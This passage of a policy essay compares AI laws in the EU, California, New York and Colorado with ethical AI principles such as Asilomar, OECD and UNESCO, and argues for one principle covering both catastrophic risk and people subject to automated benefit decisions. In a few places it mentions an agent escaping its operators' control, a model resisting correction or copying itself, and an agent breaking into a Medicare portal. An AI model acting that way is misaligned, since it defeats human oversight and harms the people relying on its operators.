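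If a high-risk system is in use before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. If an agency installs a benefits program in November 2027, claimants could therefore wait almost three years for the rules to apply to it.

It is unclear when the right to an explanation takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026, and the amending law does not postpone it. But the right covers only "high-risk" systems, and the law did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a court might conclude that the right has no effect until those rules apply. For now, a claimant who wants an explanation has a safer case under the GDPR, if it covers the decision about her.

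Some protections arrived sooner. Since 2 December 2026, the amended Act has banned AI systems for making realistic intimate images of people without their consent, the kind of abuse that Kamala Harris described at the 2023 summit. The amending law also lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, though it does not oblige them to look. They need this data to compare how a program treats different groups.

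Rules on how AI is used may also be harder to introduce. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, while thousands of employers, banks and public agencies in 27 countries use high-risk systems. Regulators could negotiate one code of practice with the model companies, but high-risk systems need standards for many different jobs.

### California's thresholds and its rules about bosses

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (text in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises the qualifying incidents as help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes committed by AI acting on its own, and loss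 of control.

An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set the first threshold at 100 people. Both numbers are far below the million deaths in the MIT panel's definition of catastrophic harm, and further below extinction. A low threshold suits a law meant to prevent disasters, because it requires companies to look for danger well before humanity's future is at stake. But California's law uses “catastrophic” for much smaller harms than most research on existential risk does.

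California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts catastrophic risks with more immediate ones such as bias and loss of privacy.

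Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Two weeks later, he vetoed a bill that would have required human review when software disciplined or dismissed workers. He called the bill “overly broad” and said forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would cover part of the problem (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). From January 2027, those rules will require businesses to notify people when software replaces human judgement in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing.

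In September 2026, Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it “primarily”, a person must check the result against the data behind it or other evidence, such as a personnel file. The law does not define “primarily”, and courts will probably have to interpret it, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026).

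Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 947 does not cover hiring, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). So it would not help job applicants like those suing Workday. It does cover public employers, so a Californian welfare agency will not be able to dismiss a clerk solely on a program's recommendation. But nothing in SB 947 stops the agency from refusing someone's claim for benefits on that basis. The privacy agency's rules would not help the claimant either, because they apply to businesses.

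California's attorney general enforces SB 53, while ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that the attorney general, the labour commissioner and local prosecutors can all enforce SB 947.

### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York and Illinois have also passed laws about the most powerful models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original version set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315, described earlier, covers incident reports and audits.

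New York and Illinois protect job applicants through separate laws. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias, and since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate. A company can therefore comply with one set of rules while breaking the other.

Colorado focused on people subject to automated decisions. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators replaced it with SB 26-189 the following month, weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). Robert Rodriguez, one of the original law's sponsors, told CBS News (2026) that it was "pretty aggressive" and that he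 may have been ahead of his time.

Colorado's new AI law removes the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirements for risk-management programmes and yearly impact assessments (Mondaq, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026). It instead gives people rights when software "materially influences" an important decision about them. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

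A right to an explanation helps someone whose file contains a mistake, but it would not have helped the patients in Obermeyer's study, because the bias was visible only in a comparison of thousands of people. Unless someone has a duty to make such comparisons, the most widespread errors may remain despite individual rights.

### What public institutions count as AI safety

When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it defined AI safety broadly enough to cover both the existential and the affected-person sense. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, defined it to include deliberate and accidental harms, whether physical, psychological, social or economic, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. The institute itself dealt only with advanced AI, but it planned to study effects on society as well as loss of control.

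When the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the subjects to study. The institute still worked on loss of control, and later that year it launched a fund for alignment research. It therefore kept its work on existential risk but gave up part of its work on protecting people affected by automated decisions. British equality law still applies to discrimination through AI, but the institute with the closest access to frontier models no longer focuses on finding it.

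The American AI Safety Institute also dropped “safety” from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This emphasis suits neither the claimant nor people who worry about a loss of control that nobody has yet demonstrated.

In March 2024, the American government's budget office issued memorandum M-24-10, which required federal agencies to take precautions with two kinds of AI. “Safety-impacting” AI, such as a system that controlled a dam, could endanger human life, the environment or critical infrastructure, among other things. “Rights-impacting” AI, such as a system that decided benefits claims, influenced decisions about people's civil rights, opportunities or access to government services. Agencies had to take extra precautions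 against discrimination when they used rights-impacting AI.

Both of these categories protected people from AI in use rather than from extinction, so both belong to the affected-person sense of “AI safety.” Within that sense, the office used “safety” mostly for physical danger, as many engineers do, and “rights” for harms like a stopped payment.

In April 2025, memorandum M-25-21 merged the two categories into one, “high-impact” AI. Agencies must still test such systems, monitor them and offer people an appeal, but the new memorandum omits the earlier one's specific duties to look for and reduce unfair differences between groups. A single category is simpler to administer, and a benefits system clearly belongs in it. But the change shows that merging two sets of rules can remove protections that only one of them contained.

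The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on risks that emerge as it becomes more capable. These include criminal misuse, unreliable systems, loss of control, and effects on jobs and human autonomy. The 2025 edition had a separate section on bias, but the 2026 edition does not. This choice is reasonable for a report about the newest systems, but a minister who reads only this report will learn little about the simple scoring programs that decide many people's benefits.

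### One benefits claim in Europe and in Colorado

Suppose a woman in an EU country claims housing benefit in 2028. One company has trained a powerful general-purpose model, and a software firm has used it to build a claims system. The welfare agency began using the system that year, so the high-risk rules apply. The system recommends refusing her claim, and an official agrees. Responsibility is divided as follows:

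| Who | Main duties | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| **Model company** | Give the software firm technical information; test for systemic risks and reduce them | The Commission's AI Office |
| **Software firm** | Test the claims system for errors and bias; make human oversight possible | A national regulator |
| **Welfare agency** | Assign competent staff; tell claimants about the system; explain decisions on request | A national regulator |

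The claimant can ask the agency for an explanation and complain to the regulator. The Act does not give her a right to have the decision changed, so she has to use the country's ordinary benefits appeal to seek a change.

Now suppose the refusal happened because the model describes women's health problems as milder than men's, as Gemma did in Rickman's study. The agency sees only a plausible summary of her file. The software firm could find the pattern by testing, but only the model company can retrain the model, and it may not consider the problem serious enough to be a systemic risk. The amended Act helps by requiring the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the software firm needs.

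The difficulty is greater if the agency adapts a general-purpose chatbot to judge claims itself, without a software firm. The agency then takes on the duties of a provider. The company that made the chatbot must help, unless it has clearly barred customers from turning its product into a high-risk system. If it has, the agency is still responsible for a tool it may be unable to test properly.

If one company made both the model and the claims system, the AI Office supervises that company, while the national regulator still supervises the agency. A national regulator that suspects the company of breaking the rules must ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will. An equality body can also request documents, but only through the national regulator.

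Colorado's new law would help a similar claimant sooner if a private contractor used the same model to decide claims for a county. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists essential government services among the areas the law covers. From January 2027, the contractor would have to tell claimants that it uses such a system. According to Particle.news' summary, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* (2026), people also gain rights to a plain explanation, correction of their data and meaningful human review.

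The law voids contract clauses that would make the county pay for the contractor's own discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026). But unlike the EU's software firm, neither the contractor nor its supplier would have a specific duty under this law to prevent discrimination in advance. Other civil rights laws would still apply.

Colorado's law does not deal with catastrophic risk. The model company may have duties under California's SB 53, but those would not help the claimant. Even a very large number of wrong refusals would probably not count as a catastrophe under SB 53. If 200,000 people each lost $6,000, the total would be

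200,000 × $6,000 = $1.2 billion.

This loss is above the financial threshold, but it would also have to result from a single incident of a kind listed in the law, and the list does not include ordinary mistakes. The loss might qualify if the agent had escaped its operators' control and started cancelling payments.

### What falls outside both tracks

The EU Act does not apply to research and testing on AI before a company puts it on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. This exemption could leave out some accidents inside AI companies, an important concern for people who study loss of control. California's definition is better in this respect because, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it covers risks from developing and storing a frontier model as well as from using it.

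The EU Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes. It therefore does not protect a farmer whom a drone mistakes for a soldier, or address the fear that an AI system might one day control many such weapons.

Another gap concerns society's growing dependence on AI. The Act requires high-risk systems to have a means for people to stop them, but it does not specifically require a welfare agency to keep enough trained staff to pay claims once a system is off. Without those staff, officials might hesitate to stop even a system they knew was dangerous.

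### Reasons for separate rules and what they cost

Separate rules place each duty on the organisation able to carry it out. A model's developer can test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, which a welfare agency using it cannot judge. The agency knows its claimants, and the developer may never learn how it treats them, so duties towards claimants fall to the agency. Separate rules also spare small employers from requirements designed for companies that train frontier models.

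Separate rules can also advance at different speeds. New York passed the RAISE Act without first having to settle every dispute about hiring software, and California could regulate dismissals without reopening SB 53. The disadvantage is that one set can fall behind while politicians take credit for the other.

Several protections for people subject to automated decisions have been delayed or weakened. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination, and the British institute moved its focus away from bias. It does not follow that concern about extinction caused these changes. Colorado's original law, for example, had drawn significant criticism from industry. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) also mentions an order by President Trump challenging state AI laws, which works against both rules on catastrophic risk and rules on automated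 decisions.

Information can also reach the wrong regulator. Under the EU Act, a breach of fundamental rights law is a serious incident, as are deaths and major damage, so a provider may have to report discriminatory refusals. When the AI Office receives such a report, it must pass the relevant information to the regulator in the provider's home country. If an Irish company's system wrongly refuses claimants in Portugal, the information goes to the Irish regulator. The Portuguese regulator, which supervises the agency making the decisions, would have to learn about the problem some other way.

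## Whether principles for ethical and responsible AI should cover both

Each duty in a law needs someone to enforce it, which is one reason legislators have written separate rules for frontier models and for automated decisions. Principles for responsible AI are more general. In them, governments, companies or expert groups set out what those who build and use AI owe to other people. Few are legally binding, but lawmakers often start from them. The EU AI Act, for example, defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries. If the principles leave out some of the people AI could harm, later laws may leave them out too.

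### What existing principles cover

Few widely used principles mention existential risk by name. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 items from a conference in California, is an exception. Item 21 calls for risks from AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", to be subject to "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Item 22 calls for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves and could rapidly become more capable or more numerous.

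The Asilomar list offers much less to people subject to automated decisions. One principle is that an AI system involved in a court's decision should provide a "satisfactory explanation auditable by a competent human authority", but this does not cover decisions by a welfare agency. A welfare claimant could cite more general principles, such as that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, or that AI should be compatible with human dignity and rights. None of the 23 principles mentions discrimination or gives a claimant a way to challenge a decision.

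The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has roughly the opposite balance. It asks developers and users of AI to provide information that enables "those adversely affected by an AI system to challenge its output". This would help people in the claimant's position make a challenge, but it gives them no right to have it heard. In May 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". That would cover an agent that had escaped control, but the text doesn't mention catastrophe or extinction. The risks it lists are bias and threats to human rights, safety, security, privacy, labour rights and intellectual property.

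UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a longer recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. It states that people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision affecting their rights, and to put their case to a staff member who can "review and correct the decision". The closest it comes to existential risk is a concern that AI could, in the long term, challenge people's sense of their own agency. It also states that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", a rule that would help the farmer whom a drone mistakes for a soldier.

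In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, including through problems controlling them. They also listed fairness, bias and privacy as matters to address, but gave nobody a right to challenge a decision. The statement from the Paris summit of February 2025 refers in general terms to human rights and trustworthy AI, and does not mention catastrophe. The name of the meetings also changed, from the AI Safety Summit in Britain to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

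The High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people appointed by the European Commission, came close to covering both subjects in detail in draft guidelines published in December 2018. The draft gave people a right to a "human-centric" appeal or review when an AI system makes a decision. It also covered which remedy suits which mistake. If a system misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly refuses to pay, money may be enough, but a victim of discrimination may need an explanation and an apology at least as much as money.

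The same draft had a subsection on longer-term concerns. One example was AI that builds ever more powerful successors without supervision and might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had instilled those values carefully. The group called such scenarios speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but thought the possible harm was a reason to keep them in view and to spend money on learning more about them. Its members disagreed about how serious these concerns were, and described the subsection as "highly controversial". They also disagreed about the rest of their list of critical concerns, which included governments scoring citizens.

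After more than 500 comments, the group presented its final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The text still included people's ability to "contest and seek effective redress against decisions made by AI systems", but the passage on long-term concerns became vaguer. It called for regular assessments, and a footnote recorded that many people considered such concerns unrealistic.

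Häggström (2019) quoted the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, who wrote that its substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been "destroyed". The two men had worked together on passages that the group did not use, so neither was a neutral judge. Metzinger's task had been to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out, including state scoring of citizens and AI that people can no longer understand or control. By his account, industry representatives insisted on removing the term. If he is right, industry pressure weakened protections against both kinds of harm.

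| Document | Existential risk | Decision subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 (Future of Life Institute) | Named | Explanations in court; some control over personal data |
| EU draft, 2018 (High-Level Expert Group on AI) | Self-improving AI as a long-term concern, without agreement | Appeal and review |
| EU final text, 2019 (European Commission) | Regular assessment of long-term concerns | Ability to contest decisions and seek redress |
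| UNESCO, 2021 | Not named | Reasons, and staff who can correct decisions |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Catastrophic harm and problems of control, but not extinction | Fairness and bias in general |
| OECD, as revised in 2024 | Not named, though people should be able to override systems | Information for a challenge |
| Paris, 2025 | Not named | Human rights in general |

None of these documents both names existential risk and gives decision subjects a specific way to challenge what happened to them.

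### The argument for covering both

The case for filling that gap has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Principles for responsible AI state what those who build and use AI owe to the people it may harm.
2. AI may seriously harm both decision subjects and humanity as a whole.
3. Neither the timing of a harm nor uncertainty about it is, by itself, a good reason to leave its victims out.
4. Covering both groups costs less than it gains.
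5. Principles for responsible AI should therefore cover both.

Protecting people from harm is only one purpose of such principles. The OECD also wants to encourage innovation, and the Asilomar list includes sharing AI's economic benefits. The argument for covering both kinds of safety still works if protection is one of the main purposes, but it applies only to principles for everyone who builds or uses AI. A hospital's rules for its own triage software, for example, need not mention extinction.

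Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair show that automated decisions can do serious harm. The claim that AI could endanger humanity as a whole is more doubtful, and anyone who thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe is practically zero should reject the argument at this point. Thorstad's criticisms show gaps in the case for the danger, but they do not show that it is negligible. A defender can also say that AI researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent is too high to ignore. That estimate might be badly wrong, but a duty to look into a danger requires much less confidence than a duty to stop building AI.

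The fact that a harm is far in the future is a poor reason to leave out the people it would affect. A company that buries poisonous waste that will leak in 60 years wrongs the people who will drink the water, including those not yet born. Uncertainty is also a poor reason, and accepting it would leave out people subject to automated decisions too. An agency that installs a fraud-detection program does not know which claimants it will misjudge, but it owes all of them an appeal. *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017) introduces the Asilomar principle on risks by admitting that the future of AI is unclear, but people can plan for a danger without being sure that it will come.

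Uncertainty affects what duties people can reasonably have. An agency can count its program's mistakes, but, as the EU group pointed out, nobody can calculate the probability of an event so rare it may never have happened. When nobody knows how to prevent a harm, a duty to prevent it gives no guidance, but people can still act on a duty to learn more about it. The EU draft proposed something like that.

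Whether the advantages of a shared principle outweigh its disadvantages is the least certain part of the argument, and depends largely on the principle's wording. A shared principle would help with systems that raise both dangers, such as a general-purpose agent that runs a benefits system and resists correction. It would also stop a company from presenting good work on one danger as if it had dealt with the other. But drafters have limited time and may fail to agree. A broader text also makes it easier to remove specific duties without anyone noticing, as happened when the American government merged its "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" categories.

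### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of the field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar argument about AI safety as a field of research. They compare three definitions:

- Harm-based: research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI.
- Catastrophe-based: the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.
- Engineering-based: research belongs to the field if it applies the methods of safety engineering to AI.

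They expect many researchers would accept the harm-based definition if asked, but find that people often act on one of the other definitions. Wikipedia's article, for instance, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harm, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risk.

They aim to work out which definition people ought to use. For their purposes, a good definition should explain why the recognised examples of AI safety research belong together, and it should also help to reduce harm from AI.

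The catastrophe-based definition serves the first purpose badly, they argue, because most technical work consists of experiments on existing models. Research on how a model works internally, or on how to protect it from deliberate attacks, has no special connection with catastrophe. The definition also separates problems that share a cause. For example, a language model's training text can lead it to produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions. The engineering-based definition would exclude proposals to license large models and Bostrom's work on why agents might seek power, because neither is engineering. A definition broader than harm would include research that has nothing in common.

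For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the definitions. The harm-based community ranks projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent, and politicians consult whoever knows most about preventing it. The other two communities rule out some projects and experts from the start, so they may miss the best ones.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry about gatekeeping. Two teams might run the same experiment on an existing model, but under the catastrophe-based definition, only the team that tied its results to future systems would be doing AI safety. And companies could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. They conclude that AI laboratories should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that funders should consider research that never mentions catastrophe.

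They make a good case against the two rival definitions, but they also claim that no narrower definition could do better than theirs. They do not test a definition limited to serious harm, like Varshney and Alemzadeh's, which would cover both stopped payments and extinction while leaving out small annoyances.

The harm-based definition determines which projects belong to the field but does not rank them. In the imagined community, the ranking comes from a further assumption that people choose projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent. A real community could adopt the definition and still spend 99 per cent of its money on preventing extinction. Equally, reserving the term “AI safety” for catastrophes need not leave claimants worse off if AI ethics had its own conferences and funders.

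Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer the opposite worry, that work on catastrophe would lose its priority. They say it would keep its priority if it were the better way to reduce harm, though they suspect it is not. But this reopens the priority argument, which holds that a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction can outweigh any number of stopped payments. Someone who accepts that reasoning could adopt the harm-based definition and still put claimants last.

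Principles can avoid this difficulty because they state what people are owed rather than which project to fund first. The claimant's right to an appeal does not depend on how her loss compares with extinction. In this respect, the case for principles that cover both meanings of safety is stronger than the case for a field that covers both.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that their definition of AI safety leaves out much research on power and legitimacy, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on transparency as something valuable in itself. For example, an explanation that helps a rejected applicant challenge a decision may do nothing to improve the model. People who write principles for ethical AI can't leave these subjects to other fields, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini can, because the subjects are part of ethics.

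### Objections to a shared principle

A principle that covers everything from a loan refusal to human extinction might not guide anyone. Metzinger made a related complaint about the EU's final text in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, calling the idea of trustworthy AI “conceptual nonsense” because only humans can be trustworthy. A rule that “AI must not cause serious harm” has a similar fault, since it does not identify who must act. Häggström agreed with Metzinger's further charge that industry uses ethical debates to delay regulation, and vague wording makes that easier.

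Narrow principles can be just as vague as broad ones. The OECD, for example, asks for ways to override dangerous systems, but only “as appropriate”. A useful principle specifies who must do what, clearly enough that an outsider could prove a company had broken it. Broad principles can meet this standard, but they take more care to write.

Another objection is that the two kinds of harm need different remedies. Extinction has to be prevented in advance, perhaps by licensing the training of frontier models, but such a licence would not help someone who has lost housing benefit and needs a way to appeal. One detailed rule could not cover both cases, but a general duty could, because it can take different forms in each. The EU draft already took this approach by calling for more testing and stricter governance the more autonomy a system has.

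Critics may also fear that speculative risks will displace proven ones. The experiments with news headlines found no consistent distraction among the public, but a drafting committee has a limited number of meetings and could spend most of them arguing about superintelligence. Setting minimum protections for people subject to automated decisions first would reduce this danger. No estimate of a larger risk should be able to override those protections, such as a claimant's right to an appeal.

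The most serious objection is that preventing harm is not all that people are owed. This is familiar from the claimant whose agency refuses to give its reasons, but it applies to existential risk too. Suppose a company calculates that training a new model has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive, that is

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 expected deaths.

Even if the company could show that the model would save two million lives by curing diseases, this would not give the company the right to take that chance on everyone's behalf. The Asilomar list touches on this when it reserves superintelligence for “the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization”, but people can benefit from something without having agreed to it. Principles therefore need separate provisions on giving reasons, equal treatment and who has the authority to impose a risk.

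### Agreement on a rule without agreement on the reasons

People who disagree about these matters may still be able to sign the same text. In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed such "incompletely theorised agreements" for AI policy. They took the idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that judges often agree on a verdict without agreeing on the theory behind it.

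Two members of a drafting committee can vote for the same principle for different reasons. One might want every important system to have an off switch because she remembers Robodebt, and the other because a future model could resist control.

The agreement holds only as long as the sentence specifies what to do. If it requires "proportionate" testing, the two members will have to decide how much testing a particular model needs, and they will disagree again because their reasons differ. The approach therefore suits selected policies better than a complete theory of responsible AI.

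Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a related danger in what they call compartmentalised coexistence. Two communities can form a coalition and present a united front to regulators while each works on its own agenda. Shared problems may then go unnoticed, and people can invoke the other side's concerns as cover without changing what they do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour working through the disagreements openly, for example by jointly attacking a system to find its weaknesses or by designing tests together. They do not think every difference can or should disappear.

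Drafters could follow this advice by publishing their disagreements alongside the principles. The EU group did so in its public draft, which identified the subjects its members had failed to agree on. The final version mentions the dispute about long-term concerns mainly in a footnote.

### One principle, two principles or shared procedures

Drafters could cover both groups with one broad principle. The OECD's safety principle, that AI systems should not pose “unreasonable safety and/or security risks”, is close to this. Such wording is short, easy to agree to and unlikely to become outdated. But an official who has never considered existential risk will not learn about it from this wording, and a company that checks only for bias can claim to have complied.

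Separate sets of principles are more specific, and specialists can write each set without first settling the dispute between the fields. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It came from a conference of more than 100 experts in April 2026 and concerns AI's capacity to “create or amplify global catastrophic risks” in those two areas. Readers would not expect it to cover decisions about housing benefit. But with separate principles, someone has to decide which set applies. An general-purpose agent that decides benefit claims might fall under both, or its developer and the welfare agency might each assume that the other was responsible.

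A third design requires everyone to follow the same steps but sets thresholds according to how dangerous the system is. Building regulations work similarly. People must be able to escape any building in a fire. A garden shed needs only one door for this, but a tower needs protected stairwells, alarms and regular drills. Under this design, a system that becomes more dangerous has to meet stricter requirements without anyone having to reclassify it first.

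The main difficulty with shared procedures is setting the thresholds. If a committee copies them from one kind of risk to the other, it will either require small employers to take the precautions of a frontier laboratory or hold a laboratory only to an employer's checklist. Separate rules are therefore still useful for the details. For the general duty to prevent harm, shared procedures seem better than the alternatives because they are specific enough that violations can be identified, and they do not require classifying every system as one kind of risk or the other.

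### A draft of one principle

A principle of this kind might read:

> Anyone who develops or uses an AI system, or other software that makes decisions about people, must find out what serious harm it could credibly cause, to whom, and whether anyone could undo it. They must keep the power to stop the system or reverse its effects, and let people outside their organisation check both their findings and this power. The more severe the harm and the harder it is to reverse, the stronger the evidence, controls and outside review must be. If nobody could reverse the harm, all three must be in place before the work begins.

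The words "other software" are there because schemes like Robodebt may not count as AI under the OECD's definition and probably fall outside the EU Act. "To whom" is included because a good average can hide the people who fare worst, as happened with the hospital algorithm.

The word "credibly" in the draft keeps the largest imaginable harm from dominating every assessment. The Asilomar principle ties precautions to expected impact, which usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Even an invented one-in-a-billion probability of extinction gives eight expected deaths, so a strict reader could demand an extinction assessment of a spam filter. The draft requires someone to describe a route from the system to the harm, which outside reviewers can then dispute. A spam filter has no such route, but a model that is good at hacking and can copy itself to other computers might.

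The draft would apply to a benefits program and to the training of a frontier model as follows:

| Duty | Benefits program | Training a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| **Assess the harm** | Count wrongly flagged claimants in each group, and find out what a month without money does to them | Predict which dangerous abilities the model may gain, and test for them at set points during training |
| **Stop or reverse** | Keep paying during a review; correct mistakes and refund people quickly | Decide in advance which results will halt training; restrict the model's network access and protect it from theft |
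| **Outside review** | An independent appeal for each claimant, and an auditor for the program as a whole | Independent evaluators, and a public authority that can refuse permission to continue |

For the benefits program, how reversible the harm is depends mainly on time. Suppose the program wrongly stops 400 payments a month. If a correction takes eight months, the number of people going without their money at any moment is about

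400 × 8 = 3,200.

If a correction takes two weeks, the number is about 200. The program makes the same mistakes in both cases, but far fewer people fall behind with their rent. An agency with quick corrections could therefore reasonably start with weaker evidence about accuracy. It could also begin with a trial in which officials decide 500 claims without seeing the program's recommendations, so that its mistakes harm no one, and then compare their decisions with the recommendations.

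A company training a frontier model has no equally harmless trial, because an early version may already be dangerous. It can train in stages and stop if a test finds an ability it had agreed to treat as a warning. But reversing the decision does little once a model has escaped, so safety depends almost entirely on stopping in time, which requires someone to notice what the model is doing. OpenAI could switch off the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, but that was of little use during the weeks when nobody knew about the break-in.

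Outside review would also work differently. A claimant knows when her benefits have stopped and can appeal herself. People put at risk by a training run may never hear of it, and most of them live in other countries, so a public authority has to act for them. The draft doesn't settle which authority has the right to do that. An appeal body can often decide a benefits claim from ordinary documents, whereas evaluators of a frontier model need access to systems that companies keep secret.

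The word "stronger" also needs different details in each case. A government could set a maximum rate of wrongly stopped payments and measure whether an agency stays below it, but there is no agreed maximum for the chance of extinction. Even a one in a million chance would amount to 8,000 expected deaths per training run, and no existing test could show that the chance was so low. A strict reader might conclude that companies must stop training their most capable models until they have better evidence. A company could object that this would delay medicines and other benefits, and that people would die without them. The draft does not resolve that dispute, but it requires the company to present its evidence to someone who can refuse permission.

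The two sets of duties can conflict when they apply to the same model. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous ability in a model that a welfare agency uses to pay claimants, and shuts the model down that afternoon. This would satisfy a principle about preventing catastrophe, but thousands of people may miss their payments. Under the draft, the developer would have to consider those people before releasing the model, and the agency would have to keep another way to pay them.
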